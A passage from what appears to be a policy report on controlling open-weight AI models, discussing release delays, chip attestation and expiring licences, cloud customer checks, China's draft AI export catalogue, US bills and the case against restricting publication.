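Pilz and colleagues made much the same point two years earlier, and they describe how the time should be used. Leading developers should test their models for dangerous abilities and report what they find to the government, so that people can prepare for the threats. Defenders can also use the leading models while attackers have only weaker ones, for example to find and repair software flaws before attackers can use a public model to exploit them. The performance effect helps here, because whoever has the most compute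 should also have the best tools for defence.

When AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardened simulated network, British companies learned roughly what an open model might be able to do to them in 2027. In an afternoon, a company can switch on the Windows protection that was missing from the test, and within a few months it can hire someone to watch for alarms. Replacing old industrial equipment that can't be updated takes years, so a six-month delay would make little difference there.

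Toner's argument is weaker where defence is slow or attack has a lasting advantage. Pilz and colleagues say biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker even when the defender has a better model. They want governments to watch for abilities that favour attackers and intervene early, if necessary by restricting their spread. Six months would still be useful for some specific tasks, such as getting DNA synthesis companies to check what their customers are buying, but developing and distributing a vaccine could easily take longer.

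Delay also holds up companies and researchers who would have used the next open model for harmless work, including defenders who can't send sensitive data to a closed model's developer. And the extra time can go unused, since many small companies take months to install a security update.

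## Whether chips, clouds or publication rules can reach public weights

Once a developer has published a model, export controls on chips affect only its largest uses. Several proposals would give governments more control by building rules into the chips, making cloud companies check their customers, or stopping developers from publishing some weights.

### Chips that enforce rules

Most plans for controlling chips after their sale start with attestation, which lets an outsider check what software a chip is running. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside each chip. When the chip loads a program, a protected part of the chip calculates the program's fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the program. It then signs the fingerprint with the key. A regulator can check that the signature came from a genuine chip and look up the fingerprint in a list of approved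 programs.

Gomes wants to use such hardware to make open-weight models safer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access to models pushes people towards smuggled chips and unsupervised providers, so governments should let weights circulate and supervise the hardware instead. The most ambitious design it discusses is FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), which Petrie and colleagues described in 2025. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks whether the chip's use follows a set of rules. Owners could combine the results from many chips to prove, for example, that a training run used less than a set number of FLOP, without revealing the model or the data. The owner, a government or a group of governments could update the rules later.

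Gomes suggests starting with three rules:

- Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a compute threshold, which regulators would set well below the frontier.
- The most capable models run only in registered copies tied to particular hardware, so that nobody can duplicate them.
- Chips report to an authority at regular intervals and lose some of their functions if they miss a report.

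The first two rules would do little about a model like Kimi K3. As with the EU's threshold, a threshold low enough to record ordinary fine-tuning would also cover many hobbyists and small businesses. Tying copies to hardware works only if the developer encrypts the weights so that only approved chips can unlock them, and Moonshot published K3 unencrypted.

A chip could refuse to load any file with K3's fingerprint, but changing a single weight would produce a new fingerprint. Regulators would then have to list the models they permit instead of those they forbid, and everyone who fine-tuned a model would need approval for the result. Gomes doesn't propose this, and stresses that the three rules leave people free to train and deploy what they like.

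Regular reporting is more useful because it works whatever model the chip is running. A chip could store a licence, check it offline, and slow down or stop when the licence expired. The owner would renew the licence over the internet or by physical delivery. Gomes mentions a smuggling ring that used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. If those chips had needed renewals from an authority that checked their location, the buyers might not have been able to use them for long.

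Expiring licences would therefore make the existing export controls harder to evade, which matters for training and large deployments. They would not stop a licensed owner in Texas from using K3 to attack a company network. Gomes also suggests limiting the compute available to workloads without attestation, but any limit high enough for ordinary businesses would also let an attacker use 16 chips.

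### How far the technology has come

Parts of this hardware already exist. Many processors have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that can prove what software it is running and keep its data secret from the rest of the machine. But most of these are in general-purpose processors, which ran language models about 12 times slower on average than AI chips in a comparison Gomes cites. Nvidia is trying to extend the protection to its AI chips.

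Software for preventing unauthorised copies is at an earlier stage. One research system, Keyfort, can move a protected program to another machine in 0.7 seconds without letting anyone clone it, but that figure is for programs with up to 16 kilobytes of data, and K3's weights are roughly 100 million times as large.

FlexHEG is further from use. Its designers acknowledge that early versions may have to trade some security for more sophisticated rules. The full version needs new chips, so it depends on Nvidia and TSMC. Gomes thinks getting them to adopt it is a bigger obstacle than the engineering. When the paper appeared in April 2026, nobody knew whether they would adopt it voluntarily or wait until a law required it.

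Chips already in use could get at most some of the functions. There are probably around 20 million of these chips, though the evidence allows only a crude estimate. Epoch AI estimates that two million chips were smuggled into China. Adding the million or more H20s from 2024 gives about three million. China had about 15 per cent of the world's AI cluster performance in 2025, according to Epoch AI data in Gomes. If it had the same share of the chips, the world total was about 20 million.

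The estimate may be too high, because many of China's chips are slower than average and the 15 per cent probably misses some of the smuggled ones. It may also be too low, because it leaves out older chips in China and everything sold in 2026.

Gomes accepts that old chips would stay outside the scheme for years, and compares this to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals gradually. The uncontrolled share of the world's compute would shrink as companies replaced their hardware. A gradual phase-out is a good way to control frontier training, which needs many new chips, but a poor way to prevent misuse of public models, because a few remaining uncontrolled chips are enough for that. If 99 per cent of 20 million chips disappeared, the other 200,000 could still run 12,500 copies of K3, assuming they had as much memory as H200s. Even Puri's old V100s would be enough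 for a phishing or disinformation campaign.

Consumer hardware would be even harder to include. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on their own computers, where no cloud company can monitor what they do. A government could in theory require licence checks in every new gaming card and laptop, but hundreds of millions of people would then need its permission to use their own computers, and existing machines would still work without the checks.

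### Cloud companies that check their customers

Many people who run large open models rent the chips, so the cloud company can refuse to serve them. The November 2026 rule already pushes suppliers to find out whether foreign data centres serve Chinese companies. A wider scheme could require cloud companies everywhere to verify each customer's identity and work out what the customer is doing.

They could often recognise large training runs without reading any data, because during training all the chips run near full power for weeks and constantly exchange results. Inference is more irregular. But neither power use nor network traffic shows what the model's answers are used for. A security team testing its own network with K3 and a criminal attacking someone else's would send the model similar commands, and their chips would behave in much the same way.

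Companies also routinely run open models on rented chips, so a 16-chip rental to run K3 would look like thousands of others. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent, and told Reuters that it runs its Chinese models only through approved US providers (Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* lists Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that can host such models.

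Suppose 10,000 customers each rent 16 chips, and ten of the customers are criminals. A test that caught nine of the criminals and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other customers would flag about 100 honest ones. No known test is that accurate, because criminals and honest customers use their chips for the same work.

Companies that run a model and sell its answers have a better chance of spotting an attack than those that only rent out chips, but a customer they turn away can rent chips instead. Trusted execution environments, the hardware behind attestation, can make checking harder because they also hide the customer's data from the cloud company. Monitoring would then have to run inside the protected area, using software the customer could not change.

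Customer checks become more useful as rentals get larger. The attacks on 10,000 networks in the earlier example would occupy 750 H100s for nearly three months. Few new customers ask for that much, so a cloud company could investigate who owns each business and whether its stated purpose is plausible. But a careful attacker could split the work into 47 rentals of 16 chips. Detecting this would require cloud companies to pool their customer records, which would also give governments detailed information about lawful computing.

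Training a new frontier model is harder to split up than running an existing one, and only a limited number of operators can supply the thousands of linked chips it requires. Customer checks can therefore support controls on new models much better than they can limit the use of models whose weights are already public.

In the summer of 2026, Trump administration officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with them, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The officials shelved these ideas after an outcry from the technology industry.

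Such a ban would hurt companies like Zhipu (Z.ai), which sells its models through Amazon's cloud. It would not necessarily have affected Umans, which ran K3 on Amazon's chips without Moonshot's involvement. The US government could go further and forbid American cloud companies to run the weights for anyone, but customers could still use foreign hosts or their own machines.

### Control at the moment of publication

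In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control over who can use a model's weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

Before a model's weights are public, a government can restrict access to it. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access resumed the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The directive was enough because customers were using the models through Anthropic. An order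 to Moonshot could not do the same to K3, because people can run K3 without Moonshot.

A publication rule is a substitute for compute controls and does not repair them. It restricts model weights rather than the chips that run them, though training compute may help determine which models it covers. It would work the same way in a country with no chip controls, and it can't affect models that are already public.

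### China's draft export catalogue

The strongest open-weight models come from China, so the Chinese government has more power over the next public model than the US government does. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the draft would require a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any of three conditions:

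- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export

Parameter count currently matters more than training compute, the other numerical condition. ChinaTalk (2026) reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10^26 FLOP by 20 October, and that the largest training runs used about 2 × 10^25. Four models, including K3, had more than 2 trillion parameters. A developer could avoid that threshold by making its next model slightly smaller. The ranking condition is harder to plan for, because the draft names no ranking body and counts measures as different as safety, training efficiency and number of uses.

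The draft would also ban exporting some AI technology for generating malicious code, if it can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Foreigners could still use restricted models through apps and online services, but deploying such a model on foreign infrastructure would count as an export.

The draft would not bring K3 back under control, since it exempts technology that open-source release has already put in the public domain. New open releases would probably get lenient treatment too. The commerce ministry promises automatic licensing for open-source development, which would let exports proceed once the company had registered them (Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). In its current form, the draft would do more to give Beijing advance notice of a release than to prevent one.

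Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) gives the licensing of model weights as an example. It is less clear whether posting weights for anyone to download also counts. ChinaTalk notes that companies have to describe exports they make without a contract, and says this may refer to open-sourcing. A month after the announcement, Akin still described the scope of registration as unsettled.

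Developers may have already reacted to the proposed rule. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights. Tencent had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot had done something similar with K3.1 Pro. These decisions may have other causes. A company can usually earn more from a strong model by keeping it closed, and hackers had recently used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. ChinaTalk warns that companies may instead rush to release large models before the rule becomes final, because public technology is exempt.

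Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the catalogue as a consultation draft on 3 December. Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not stopping the flow of open models now but is making clear that it could.

### What the United States has considered

The US government has so far left open weights alone. The Diffusion Rule exempted them, and in August 2026 the White House excluded them from its voluntary programme for testing new models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the government might still review an open model after a leap in its capabilities. After publication, the government could warn people about the model but could not withdraw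 it.

In November officials were discussing a milder measure that would require US companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. In Congress, a bill to promote American open models would also publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). To encourage American releases, the Manhattan Institute proposes giving leading laboratories the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate on security, on condition that they publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations.

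Other bills would let the government block dangerous models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft with this power, and the FRONTIER Act in the House would let the government halt deployment. Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft. Under it, a federal judge in Washington, DC, could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a threat would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

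For a closed model, 72 hours may be soon enough, because the developer can still switch the model off. For an open-weight model, the evaluation and the court order would both have to come before release. These bills would also have little power over developers in China, unless those developers had staff or business in the United States.

### The case against restricting publication

Restrictions would take tools away from researchers and defenders as well as from attackers. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta argued to the White House that open models speed up innovation and cyber defence, and Nvidia's alliance for open security tools grew from a handful of members to more than 230. These companies have commercial reasons to favour open models, just as OpenAI and Anthropic have reasons to oppose cheap competitors. The argument for open models is still good for defenders who need to modify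 a model or can't send confidential data to its developer. It is weaker for the hardest security work, because the best closed models are much better than K3 at finding and exploiting flaws.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, favour a compromise in which developers publish a model only after showing they can manage its risks. That would preserve most open releases, though evaluators would sometimes have to judge what people might do with a model after months of fine-tuning.

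A second drawback is dependence on a few suppliers. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries had public cloud regions and only 30 had any with AI chips. In other countries, a downloadable model may be the only capable one that people can run under their own control. Anthropic's customers learned in June that a foreign government's order can cut off access to a closed model overnight. A company that already has a model's weights on its own server can keep running them after such an order.

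Open weights can create dependence too. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that Chinese companies give models away to sell the products around them. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) notes that Indian businesses using DeepSeek and Alibaba models now face uncertainty about future releases. They can keep the version they have, but it will gradually fall behind newer models.

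In the United States, requiring a licence to publish weights might also violate the First Amendment right to free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about exporting encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code. Weights are a harder case because nobody can read trillions of them to understand an idea, as programmers do with each other's source code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections. These could include quick decisions and review by a judge, both of which would make it harder to hold back a model on weak evidence.

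The most serious practical objection is that someone elsewhere may publish a similar model. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous. According to Just Security, export controls on open models will probably be porous for much the same reason. The day after the US order against Anthropic, Zhipu published GLM-5.2 and advertised that any business could use it, regardless of borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen (Lawfare).

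These releases are weaker evidence of substitution than they seem. Zhipu must have trained GLM-5.2 well before the order, and the model did far worse than the best US models on AISI's simulated company network. Customers who lost Fable could use the released models for some work, but those models could not give an attacker Fable's full abilities.

A restriction can therefore keep a dangerous ability out of public hands as long as every developer that has the ability complies. Only a few developers are at the frontier, nearly all of them in the United States and China, so the two governments might be able to enforce a restriction together for a time. But more developers will reach the same ability as training gets cheaper, and the restriction fails if any one of them publishes its weights.
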